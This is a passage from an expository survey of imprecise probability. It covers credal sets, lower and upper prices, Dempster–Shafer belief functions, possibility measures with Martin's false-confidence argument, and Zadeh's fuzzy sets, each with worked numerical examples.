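If someone has no preference between a bet on the unknown coin and a sure $40, and still has none when the $40 is raised to $41, she is not indifferent between the original two options. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and they call the options incomparable for her. Kaplan explains the difference by how the lack of preference arises, since an indifferent agent has determined that the options are equally good and an undecided one has not.

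A set of probabilities explains her behaviour. If the bet pays $100 on heads and she allows any credence from 0.2 to 0.8, its expected value ranges from $20 to $80. Both $40 and $41 are more than the bet's expected value under some of those credences and less under others. Only an offer above $80 would exceed it under all of them.

Kaplan also constructed the set from incomplete preferences. The construction starts with all the ways of filling in the agent's missing preferences that satisfy the other axioms. A theorem like Savage's then gives each completed ranking its own probability function and utility function, and the probability functions together represent her beliefs. This approach drops only completeness, the axiom that seemed hardest to justify.

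The small-improvement test doesn't refute the precise Bayesian by itself, because an agent with an exact value for the bet might also hesitate if she couldn't tell what that value was. Kaplan and Levi think an agent could hesitate even with perfect self-knowledge, and this is easier to believe about the bag than about the coin.

### Missing correlations and disagreeing experts

Imprecision can also come from judgements that are themselves exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to rain on Saturday and 0.6 to rain on Sunday, and says nothing about how the two days are related. Rain on both days can't be more probable than rain on Sunday, so its probability is at most 0.6. The two probabilities add up to 1.3, so the events must overlap by at least 0.3. In general,

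max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min{p(X), p(Y)}.

A single distribution must assign rain on both days one probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The natural choice is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but this assumes that the days are independent, which the forecaster never said. The expected number of rainy days is still exactly 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, however the days are related. Walley (1999) gives a similar case in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, with two coin "tosses", each fair, where someone may place the second coin by hand to match the first or differ from it. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 1/2, but the expected number of heads is exactly 1.

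Disagreement is another source of imprecision. Suppose one expert gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, a second gives them 2/3 each, and both consider X and Y independent. The obvious compromise is to average their probabilities:

- X and Y each get (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/2.
- "X and Y" gets (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18.

Independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than 5/18. The average therefore makes X evidence for Y, although both experts deny this. A set containing the two original functions keeps the independence and records the disagreement.

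The correlation makes sense for an onlooker who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. If X happens, that favours the second expert, who gives both X and Y higher probabilities than the first does. The onlooker is in the same position as someone who thinks a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. But the average misrepresents what the experts jointly believe. The problem gets worse if their utilities differ too. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that no single compromise between the experts' probabilities and utilities then respects all the preferences they share.

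Levi thought an individual could be in conflict in the same way as a group, so a set was the right representation for both. He also required the set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he argued that these averages are potential resolutions of the conflict, which someone who has suspended judgement should not rule out. But convexity brings back the function that destroys the experts' independence.

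Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, rejects convexity for a different reason. If you know that a coin is strongly biased but not which way, a convex set will include a probability of 1/2 for heads, which you know is not the coin's chance. This objection is good if the functions in the set are hypotheses about chances, but weaker if they are credences, since 1/2 could be a sensible credence in heads even for someone who knows that the chance is something else. Either way, adding averages of the functions to the set never changes the smallest or largest expected value of a gamble, so the dispute matters for independence but not for the prices below.

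### From sets to prices

Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) was an early statement of the view that a credal set represents an agent's beliefs. Mahtani explains that whatever is true of every probability function in the set is true of the agent. If they all give snow on New Year's Day a probability of at most 0.4, her credence is at most 0.4. If they disagree about whether snow is more likely than fog, the question of which she thinks more likely has no answer. Joyce compares the functions to members of a committee who each have exact opinions, and the agent holds the opinions they all share.

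The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any function in the set gives it, and equals 1 minus the lower probability of the event's negation. A gamble's lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected values across the functions in the set.

Walley interprets an agent's lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price at which she is committed to buying it, and her upper expectation as the lowest price at which she is committed to selling it. She need not trade at prices between the two. De Finetti required a single fair price for both buying and selling, a requirement that the statistician Cedric Smith questioned in 1961.

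Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if a football team wins, up to 0.2 for one that pays 1 if it draws, and up to 0.1 for one that pays 1 if it loses. These prices are her lower probabilities. They add up to 0.7, and the credal set contains every way of distributing the other 0.3 among the three results. She is also considering a gamble with the payoffs in the last column.

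| Result | Lower probability | Upper probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Draw | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | −6 |

The gamble's expected value is lowest if the spare 0.3 all goes to a loss, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. It is highest if the 0.3 all goes to a win, which gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.2. She should therefore be willing to buy the gamble for anything below 2.4 and sell it for anything above 7.2.

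### Sure loss, coherence and natural extension

The weakest condition on her prices is that they avoid sure loss. If she would pay 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three tickets, a bookmaker could sell her all of them for 1.1. Exactly one of them pays 1, so she would lose 0.1 whatever the result. No probability function gives the three results probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so her credal set would be empty.

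Coherence is stricter. Suppose she keeps the original prices of 0.4 for a win and 0.2 for a draw, but says she would pay at most 0.5 for a ticket on "win or draw". Nobody can exploit this to guarantee her a loss. But she would pay 0.6 for the two separate tickets, which together pay the same, so 0.5 can't be her highest price.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* derives coherence from four assumptions about the gambles an agent accepts. She accepts any gamble that pays a positive amount in every state and none that loses in every state. If she accepts a gamble, she accepts it at any positive multiple of its stakes, and if she accepts two gambles, she accepts them together. Her highest buying prices, which I'll write as L(f) for a gamble f, then satisfy three conditions:

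- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).
- L(cf) = c × L(f) for every positive number c.

The second condition is an inequality because two gambles may hedge each other. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails are together worth exactly 1, even to someone who would pay only 0.2 for each.

Prices are coherent in this sense if and only if they are the lower expectations of some credal set. This envelope theorem is the counterpart of de Finetti's Dutch book theorem. It doesn't require the agent to have a fair price for everything, but its conclusion is weaker because several credal sets can produce the same prices.

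Natural extension is Walley's method for working out what an agent's existing prices imply about a new gamble. It gives the highest price that her existing commitments force her to accept, and adds nothing else. The football gamble is equivalent to a certain loss of 6, plus 16 tickets on a win and 10 on a draw. A win then brings −6 + 16 = 10, a draw −6 + 10 = 4 and a loss −6. She already values those tickets at 0.4 and 0.2, so she is committed to paying

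−6 + 16 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.4.

This equals the lower expectation, which we found by taking the minimum expectation over the credal set. Natural extension also corrects her price for "win or draw" from 0.5 to 0.6.

Some critics argue that agents with imprecise credences are still open to a Dutch book. Bradley answers with the example of an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. A very cautious agent might pay nothing for a ticket on yellow and nothing for a ticket on blue. If her prices for an event and its negation had to add up to 1, she would have to pay almost 1 each for "not yellow" and "not blue". A bookmaker could then sell her those tickets at 0.9 each and "not red" at 0.6. She would pay 2.4 for the three tickets, exactly two of which would pay out 1 each, so she would lose 0.4.

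The argument fails because her refusal to bet on yellow doesn't show that she is confident the marble won't be yellow. She refuses because she has so little evidence, and she need pay no more than 0.3 for a bet on "not yellow", the probability that the red marbles guarantee. A bookmaker could force her to take one side of every bet, but Bradley doubts that this would reveal her beliefs. If the bookmaker forced her to price every ticket at either 0 or 1, she would have to bet as if she were certain of everything.

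Williamson objects that one-sided prices don't reveal beliefs very well either, since an agent may refuse to bet unless the odds are extremely favourable. He has a point. A shopkeeper's buying and selling prices differ because she wants a profit, so we can't infer her credences from the gap. Walley's prices measure belief only if the agent has no other reason to refuse a bet. But using fair prices to measure belief requires a similar assumption, and also the assumption that fair prices exist.

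### Why the intervals are not enough

Recording only an interval for each event is simpler but can lose information. With the unknown coin, heads and tails have the same interval, and the intervals alone don't show that the probabilities of heads and tails always add up to 1.

Walley demonstrates the loss with another football match, about which someone makes only three comparisons. She thinks that a win is no more likely than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability functions that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have a probability of 1/2 and a loss has none. At another, a win still has 1/2, but a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. At the last corner, all three results are equally likely. A win therefore has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between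 0 and 1/3.

Now suppose we keep only those three intervals. They also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which make a draw likelier than a win and so contradict her second judgement. The difference affects both her bets and her inferences:

| | Original set | Intervals only |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation of a gamble that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw | 0 | −1/6 |
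| Lower probability of a win, if she learns that the team didn't lose | 1/2 | 2/5 |

A precise Bayesian doesn't have this problem, because the probabilities of the individual states determine everything else. Specifying lower expectations for all gambles avoids most of it, but Walley thinks that even these sometimes leave out too much. If the lower expectation of X − Y is 0, the agent considers X at least as good as Y, but we can't tell whether she strictly prefers it. So he suggested that a general theory should start from the gambles an agent accepts or from her partial preferences.

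The width of an interval is also a poor measure of Keynes's weight of evidence, although Walley tentatively proposed it as one. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The agent now has more evidence, but her interval for heads may still be wide. An interval can also be narrow because of a symmetry in the problem, even when the agent has little evidence. Credal sets distinguish the fair coin from the unknown one, but they don't provide the scale for weight that Keynes lacked.

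### Whether evidence can require imprecision

People who accept imprecise credences disagree about whether they are ever required. Joyce thinks they are, so he considers it irrational for an agent with only slight evidence about snow on a distant New Year's Day to have a credence of exactly 0.35 that it will snow. Carr (2019) argues that precise credences are always permissible.

Those who think imprecision is sometimes required need to say how much. One answer is the chance grounding thesis, which Roger White formulated without endorsing. Under this thesis, an agent's credences should cover exactly the chances that her evidence leaves open. If she knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, her credence in heads should cover that whole range. But hardly anyone can strictly rule out that the coin in their pocket is heavily biased one way or the other, so the thesis has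 the strange result that their credence in heads should cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Joyce proposed a weaker rule, which applies only when the range of chances is all the relevant evidence the agent has. Mahtani illustrates it with a coin drawn at random from a bag in which each coin with a chance v of heads is paired with one whose chance is 1 − v. The drawn coin's chance of heads could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but the agent now has evidence of a symmetry between heads and tails, so a credence of exactly 1/2 is permissible. This seems right, and the same reasoning would probably apply to the coin in your pocket, since you know a good deal about ordinary coins.

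If imprecision is permitted but not required, known chances may still limit it. A standard principle connecting credence with chance implies that the agent's credence in heads should stay between 0.2 and 0.8, but doesn't have to cover that whole range. Richard Jeffrey took a permissive view of this kind. He didn't think a rational agent always needs precise probabilities, but said he would often adopt a uniform distribution himself in cases where Kaplan would have called it unjustifiable precision.

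The arguments for imprecision don't all support the same conclusion. Incomparability shows at most that an agent is permitted to lack exact credences, while Kaplan's argument about false precision, if it succeeds, shows that she is sometimes required to lack them. Kaplan's argument is therefore more ambitious, and it is also the most vulnerable to the objection that a set of probabilities is falsely precise too.

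### Why stop at a set?

If the evidence about the stranger's bag can't justify 54% over 55%, it doesn't seem to justify an interval that starts at 10% rather than 11% either. Perhaps the agent then needs a set of sets of probabilities, and then a set of those. Williamson calls this regress the "uncertainty escalator" and thinks the agent should stop at a single probability function.

Sturgeon would let the interval have vague boundaries. That fits the evidence better, but an agent still needs definite limits to calculate a price. Another proposal attaches a probability to each function in the set. If the agent uses these probabilities to average the functions, she is back with a single distribution. If she uses them in some other way that preserves incomparability, she departs from the standard theory as much as someone with an ordinary credal set.

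Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin instead attached degrees of reliability to the probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are evenly matched. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you know that one player is far better but not which. A precise Bayesian might give the player serving first a probability of 1/2 of winning in every match. On Gärdenfors and Sahlin's account, the most reliable probabilities are close to 1/2 in the first match, spread out in the second, and near 0 and 1 in the third. The agent sets a reliability threshold to suit the circumstances and ignores any function whose reliability falls below it. This captures more than a plain set of functions does, but now the threshold looks too exact.

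The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends stopping at sets on practical grounds. A model of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus, and a model of a cannonball's flight can leave out both. Similarly, we need sets to represent suspended judgement and incomparability, but we don't need anything more complicated. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but a precise Bayesian can use the same argument to stop at a single distribution whenever one is good enough. The argument also doesn't support the claim that the evidence itself requires a particular set.

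Walley's distinction between complete and incomplete descriptions of belief offers a better reply. If a lower probability of 0.10 only partly describes the agent's commitments, she will pay 0.10 for the ticket and might also pay 0.11. The bound can be correct even if it isn't the most she would pay, whereas a fair price of 0.10 also commits her to selling at any higher price. Joyce can't use this reply so easily, because he requires credences to be no sharper than the evidence justifies, and whether they meet that requirement depends on where the boundary lies.

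## Belief functions and possibility measures

An agent with a credal set still judges claims by their probabilities, but she allows more than one for each. In the theory of belief functions, she starts from her evidence and works out how far it supports each claim. Suppose a friend assures her that it will snow on New Year's Day. She considers him reliable in 60% of such cases, and she has no other evidence. Mahtani uses a case like this to show how belief in snow can be 0.6 while belief in no snow is 0. If the friend is unreliable, she learns nothing about the weather from his assurance, so she leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted rather than counting it as evidence against snow.

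In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a memoir about his 1976 book, Shafer (2016) credits the idea to George Hooper, a bishop who in 1699 published rules for calculating with testimony from unreliable witnesses.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A belief function comes from dividing a total of 1 among sets of states. The share that a set receives is its mass, written m. Here m({snow}) = 0.6 and m({snow, no snow}) = 0.4, and the empty set never gets any mass. Two measures follow from these shares:

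- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A.
- Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. It always equals 1 − Bel(not-A).

Snow therefore has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while the absence of snow has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. If the agent knows nothing about a coin, she puts all the mass on {heads, tails}, so each side has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If she puts all the mass on single states, belief and plausibility coincide and she has an ordinary probability function.

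Shafer explains what the numbers mean by comparing evidence to a coded message. Someone picks a code at random, using code i with probability pᵢ, and you see the message but don't know which code they used. If the message means Aᵢ when decoded with code i, you assign a mass of pᵢ to Aᵢ. The computer scientist Judea Pearl discusses a similar reading of belief, as the "probability of provability", in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. On this reading, a belief of 0.6 in snow means there is a 0.6 probability that the evidence proves it will snow. The evidence may prove neither a claim nor its negation, so the beliefs in the two can add up to less than 1.

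Shafer's agent keeps the same probabilities for the codes after she reads the message, and a Bayesian may object to this. Suppose it snows on only 5% of New Year's Days, and that the friend tells the truth when he is reliable and otherwise tosses a coin to decide what to say. The probability that he says "snow" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. Once he says it, the probability that he is reliable drops from 0.6 to 0.03/0.23, or about 0.13, and the probability of snow is only 0.17. A belief of 0.6 in snow makes sense only if his report gives her no reason to revise the probability that he is reliable.

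### Combining two witnesses

Dempster's rule combines belief functions from independent evidence. Suppose one witness, reliable with probability 0.6, says it will snow, and another, reliable with probability 0.7, says it won't. There are four cases, and we multiply the probabilities to get the mass for each:

| | Second witness reliable (0.7) | Second witness unreliable (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness reliable (0.6) | Contradiction: 0.42 | Snow: 0.18 |
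| First witness unreliable (0.4) | No snow: 0.28 | Uncommitted: 0.12 |

The witnesses contradict each other, so they can't both be reliable. The rule discards the 0.42 assigned to that case and divides the other masses by 0.58. Belief in snow is then 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31, belief in no snow is about 0.48, and about 0.21 is uncommitted. In general, if K is the total mass on contradictory pairs, the combined mass of A is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B and C whose overlap is exactly A, divided by 1 − K.

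This applies ordinary conditional probability to the witnesses' reliability rather than to the weather. Shafer came to think that the combination needed no separate mathematics, because it could be done with the probabilities of the codes.

If both witnesses say it will snow, their evidence fails to support snow only if both are unreliable. Belief in snow is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, as Hooper's rule gives. Shafer calls −log(1 − p) the weight of evidence from a witness of reliability p. These weights add, so with natural logarithms the two witnesses contribute 0.92 and 1.20, for a total of 2.12. Unlike Keynes's weight, Shafer's supports a particular claim. But adding the weights for and against a claim gives something close to what Keynes had in mind, at least when all the evidence comes from simple witnesses like these.

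The figure of 0.88 holds only if the two witnesses' reliability is independent. If both read the same forecast, the second adds much less evidence. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the products with other joint distributions. If we know nothing about how the two witnesses' reliability is related, the probability that both are unreliable could be anything from 0 to 0.3, so belief in snow could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

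In *Statistical evidence and belief functions*, Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has a method for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer had only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians must make a similar judgement when they decide, before conditioning on what they learn, whether the way they learned it matters. That is fair, but a Bayesian who suspects that two witnesses share a source can include the source in her model and calculate its effect. She would have to rearrange the evidence into independent pieces before using Dempster's rule.

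### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a probability of 0.99 of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The rule multiplies the masses for each pair of diagnoses. The only pair that agrees is tumour with tumour, whose product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides by what is left, so belief in a tumour becomes 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

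Rolf Haenni answered in 2005 that the fault was mainly in how Zadeh had modelled the case. The first doctor gives concussion no plausibility, and the second gives none to meningitis. If both are right about what they rule out, only a tumour remains. A Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers as independent likelihoods would reach the same conclusion. But if each doctor's opinion has even a one in a thousand chance of being worthless, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion and only 0.06 to a tumour.

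*Zadeh Example*, a demonstration for a statistical software package, instead assumes only that at least one doctor is right. This puts a mass of 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" and leaves a tumour with a plausibility of about 0.02. That seems sensible when doctors disagree, but the method works badly when witnesses agree. If two witnesses of reliability 0.6 and 0.7 both predict snow, the resulting belief in snow is only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, less than either witness would produce alone.

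Smets preferred not to divide by 1 − K. This keeps the contradictory mass visible, whereas the usual rule turns a nearly total contradiction into apparent certainty. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine the two opinions physically and concluded from its output that Dempster's rule was invalid. A circuit can show that the numbers can be combined another way, but not that testimony should be combined that way. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticizes the rule's "dictatorial power". Any source that gives a state zero plausibility can rule it out permanently, but so can a zero probability in Bayesian theory. Zadeh's example is a good reason to avoid zeros and to check how much mass the rule discards, but a weaker reason to abandon the rule.

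### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory assigns a number to each state, and at least one state receives 1. The possibility Π(A) of an event A is the largest number among its states, so Π(A or B) is the larger of Π(A) and Π(B). The necessity N(A) is 1 − Π(not-A), and measures how far the agent can rule out not-A.

Suppose the walker has lost her umbrella. Finding it at the office would not surprise her, so she gives the office a possibility of 1. She gives the bus 0.7 and a café 0.2.

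| Where the umbrella is | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bus | 0.7 | 0 |
| Café | 0.2 | 0 |
| Office or bus | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bus or café | 0.7 | 0 |

If she has no idea where it is, she gives every place a possibility of 1. Every event that isn't certain then has a necessity of 0. Unlike equal probabilities, these values don't depend on how she divides up the possibilities, because if she splits "bus" into two routes, each still gets 1. Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, also points out that if we only take maximums and minimums, only the order of the numbers matters. An agent can therefore use the theory when she can rank the states but can't say how much more likely one is than another. The ranking may come from a vague statement, such as "John is tall".

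Possibility measures are less flexible than belief functions. Either an event or its negation must have a possibility of 1, so an event's probability range always reaches 0 or 1. They therefore can't represent the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, which a belief function represents with a mass of 0.2 on heads, 0.2 on tails and 0.6 on the set containing both.

### Where the likeness to credal sets ends

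Every possibility measure is the plausibility measure of a belief function that assigns mass only to nested sets. In the umbrella example, the masses are 0.3 on "office", 0.5 on "office or bus" and 0.2 on all three places.

Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains the probability functions that give each event a probability between its belief and its plausibility. An event's belief and plausibility are its lower and upper probabilities in this set. In the umbrella example, the credal set contains the probability functions that give "café" at most 0.2 and "bus or café" at most 0.7. When every state has a possibility of 1, the credal set contains every probability function.

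Not every credal set comes from a belief function. Beliefs must satisfy

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

Walley's two fair "tosses", where someone may have placed the second coin by hand, violate this condition. The lower probability of heads is 1/2 for each coin but 0 for two heads, so the condition would require "at least one head" to have a lower probability of 1. But if the coins always match, the probability of at least one head is 1/2, so its lower probability can't be more than 1/2.

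The likeness also breaks down when evidence is combined. If we read the disagreeing witnesses' reports as constraints on the probability of snow, one requires at least 0.6 and the other at most 0.3. No probability satisfies both, yet Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.31 and a plausibility of 0.52. If the witnesses agree, the constraints together require a probability of at least 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.88. Shafer therefore rejects the view that beliefs are just lower bounds on unknown probabilities. Smets (2000) lists several interpretations of belief functions and blames much of the confusion in the literature on calling them all "Dempster–Shafer theory".

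Possibility theory usually combines reports by taking the lower number for each state. Similarly, if one source says someone is aged 41 to 49 and another says 45 to 52, we conclude that the person is 45 to 49. If two identical reports about the umbrella each give the café 0.2, this rule leaves it at 0.2, while Dempster's rule reduces it to 0.04. Taking the lower number is safer if one report may be a copy of the other, but it gives no extra weight to agreement between independent reports.

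Updating differs too. Take Bradley's urn again, with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue. As a belief function, this has a mass of 0.3 on red and 0.7 on {yellow, blue}. Suppose the agent learns that the marble she has drawn is not blue. Under Dempster's rule, the 0.7 moves to yellow, so red has a probability of exactly 0.3. For a credal set, Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, gives the lower probability of A after learning B as

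lower p(A and B) / (lower p(A and B) + upper p(not-A and B)).

The lower probability of red is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, and the upper probability is 1, because there may be no yellow marbles. The credal answer is right if she has learned only about the marble in her hand. Dempster's rule would be right if she had learned that the whole urn contained no blue marbles, since there would then be 30 red and 70 yellow.

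### False confidence

The strongest recent argument for possibility measures comes from statistics. Ryan Martin's *Possibilistic inferential models* argues that ordinary probability is unreliable when an analyst has data but no prior information. It relies on the false confidence theorem, which Michael Balch and colleagues published in 2019. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, spread smoothly so that no single value has positive probability. For any such method, there is some hypothesis, and some true value that makes it false, for which the method gives the hypothesis more than 95% probability in more than 99% of data sets. The same holds for any other percentages below 100%.

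Suppose, for example, that an instrument measures a quantity with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and the analyst starts with a flat prior. Her posterior distribution is then normal and centred on the reading. Whatever the reading, it puts at most 4% of its probability between −0.05 and 0.05, so she is always at least 96% confident that the quantity lies outside this interval, even when its true value is 0.

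This example looks contrived because the false hypothesis covers almost every value. Martin's own example looks less contrived. He simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 25 noisy points from the line y = 0.3 + 0.1x, which crosses zero at x = −3. A standard Bayesian analysis with a default prior tended to give high probability to the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero above −1. Martin reports a conjecture that the problem arises mainly with non-linear functions of the unknown quantities, such as the crossing point, which depends on the ratio of intercept to slope.

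A Bayesian can reply that the theorem concerns the worst case. If the quantity really did come from the analyst's prior, it would hardly ever lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and her confidence would be right on average. If she has reason to take the value 0 seriously, she should give it a lump of prior probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies. This reply is good when she believes her prior, but less convincing when she has adopted a default prior because she has nothing better.

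### What validity guarantees

Martin's alternative gives each candidate value of the unknown quantity a possibility based on how well it fits the data. For a candidate value θ, the relative likelihood R is the probability of the data under θ divided by their probability under the best-fitting value. The possibility of θ is the probability, if θ were the true value, of getting data with an R no higher than that of the observed data.

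Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.9, which gets a possibility of 1. The results that fit a fair coin no better than nine heads does are 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads. Their total probability for a fair coin is 22/1,024, so "the coin is fair" has a possibility of about 0.02 and "the coin is biased" has a necessity of about 0.98.

The method is valid, meaning that it gives a true hypothesis a possibility of α or less with probability at most α. Equivalently, it gives a false hypothesis a necessity above 1 − α with probability at most α. With the instrument, the hypothesis that the quantity lies outside the small interval gets a necessity above 0.95 only if the reading is more than about 2 from zero, which happens less than 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false. The guarantee even covers hypotheses that the analyst picks after seeing the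 data.

Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gives every hypothesis a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0 never misleads anyone. Martin therefore also cites a proof that, under standard conditions, his method uses large samples as efficiently as the best classical methods. He also shows that an agent who uses necessities as buying prices and possibilities as selling prices avoids a sure loss, at least on bets she makes after seeing the data.

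The approach can also use partial prior information. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (Martin, Singer and Williams, 2025) applies it to deciding which variables belong in a regression. The most complicated model always fits the data best, so the analyst has to add a preference for simplicity. She can say that few variables matter without giving a full probability distribution over which ones do, and the method's guarantee still holds as long as that information is correct.

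### What it costs

The main drawback is that the results are less informative than probabilities. Martin and Patel (2026) explain in *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models* that only low possibilities are informative. A possibility of 0.02 that a coin is fair is evidence against its fairness, but a possibility of 0.9 would give little reason to believe it is fair.

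These numbers closely resemble p-values, and Martin shows that a possibilistic method can match or improve on any test or confidence interval with guaranteed error rates. That should reassure statisticians who already use such procedures, but Bayesians will raise an old objection. Suppose the experimenter had planned to stop at the first tail, and it came on the tenth toss. The relative likelihood of each chance of heads would be the same as before, so a Bayesian would draw the same conclusions. But the possibility of a fair coin would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, because different results could have occurred. Someone who thinks only the actual data should matter won't accept this possibility as a measure of support.

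An analyst who changes the question may also have to build a new possibility measure. She can get the possibility of a ratio by maximising over all the slopes and intercepts that produce it, but Martin and colleagues report that this is generally less efficient than building a measure for the ratio itself.

Computation is also slow, because a direct calculation requires simulating many data sets for each candidate value on a fine grid. Martin's faster method approximates the possibility measure by a member of its credal set, draws samples from that probability distribution, and converts them back into possibilities. The approximation is harder with counts, because the possibility can jump. In the coin example, it drops from 0.021 at a chance of exactly 1/2 to 0.012 just below it, because one head then fits better than nine. Martin and Patel prove that with discrete data the approximating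 distribution generally must have lumps of probability at particular values, which depend on the data.

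## Fuzzy sets and vague terms

Belief functions and possibility measures describe how much an agent knows, but more knowledge would not settle whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, designed fuzzy sets for words like "tall".

### Degrees of membership

Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) starts from classes with no exact criterion of membership. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly aren't, but Zadeh thought starfish and bacteria were doubtful. An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't, whereas a fuzzy set A has a membership function that gives every object x a number A(x) between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a membership of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He accepted that such a function was subjective, though precise.

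He then defined "not", "and" and "or":

- The membership of x in "not A" is 1 − A(x).
- Its membership in "A and B" is the smaller of A(x) and B(x).
- Its membership in "A or B" is the larger of the two.

If every membership is 0 or 1, these rules give the usual results for ordinary sets. The maximum also follows from how Zadeh defines parts. He counts one fuzzy set as part of another if no object has a higher membership in the first than in the second. "A or B" should be the smallest set that has both A and B as parts, and taking the maximum gives that set. Similarly, the minimum gives the largest set that is part of both.

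Zadeh also considered multiplying memberships, and later writers have proposed many other rules. One of them comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who studied logics with infinitely many truth values decades before fuzzy sets existed. Suppose a man is tall to degree 0.7 and fair-haired to degree 0.4. Three rules for "and" give these results:

| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
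| Degree of "A and B" | min(a, b) | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| Tall and fair-haired | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Tall and not tall | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Tall and tall | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

For someone who is borderline tall, Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" makes "tall and not tall" completely false, but it also makes "tall and tall" less true than "tall". Taking the minimum instead keeps "tall and tall" exactly as true as "tall", but leaves "tall and not tall" partly true.

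### Two bottles

Zadeh described fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical in nature", although memberships look a lot like probabilities. The computer scientist James Bezdek explained the difference with a thirsty traveller who finds two bottles, one containing a liquid with a membership of 0.91 in the set of drinkable liquids and the other a liquid with a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. The first might be slightly swampy water, which is unpleasant but safe, while the second has a 9% chance of being something like acid. If the traveller tests both liquids, the membership stays at 0.91, but the probability becomes 1 or 0.

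The example clearly separates degrees of truth from degrees of belief, but it doesn't show that a precise Bayesian would choose the wrong bottle. Suppose clean water is worth 100 to the traveller, swampy water 91 and acid −10,000. The first bottle is then worth 91, and the second 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 10,000 = −809. The Bayesian represents the swampiness in the utilities instead of the probabilities. When critics objected to his editorial on fuzzy models, Bezdek (1994) replied in *The thirsty traveler visits Gamont* that he didn't have a low opinion of probability and only thought membership more useful in some cases.

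### Why beliefs don't combine like degrees of truth

Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera explain in *Fuzzy Logic* that fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts. Probability is not truth-functional. On one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2, but "heads and tails" has a probability of 0, while "heads and heads" has a probability of 1/2. With Walley's pair of coins, the probability of two heads could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. No formula can therefore give the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its parts alone.

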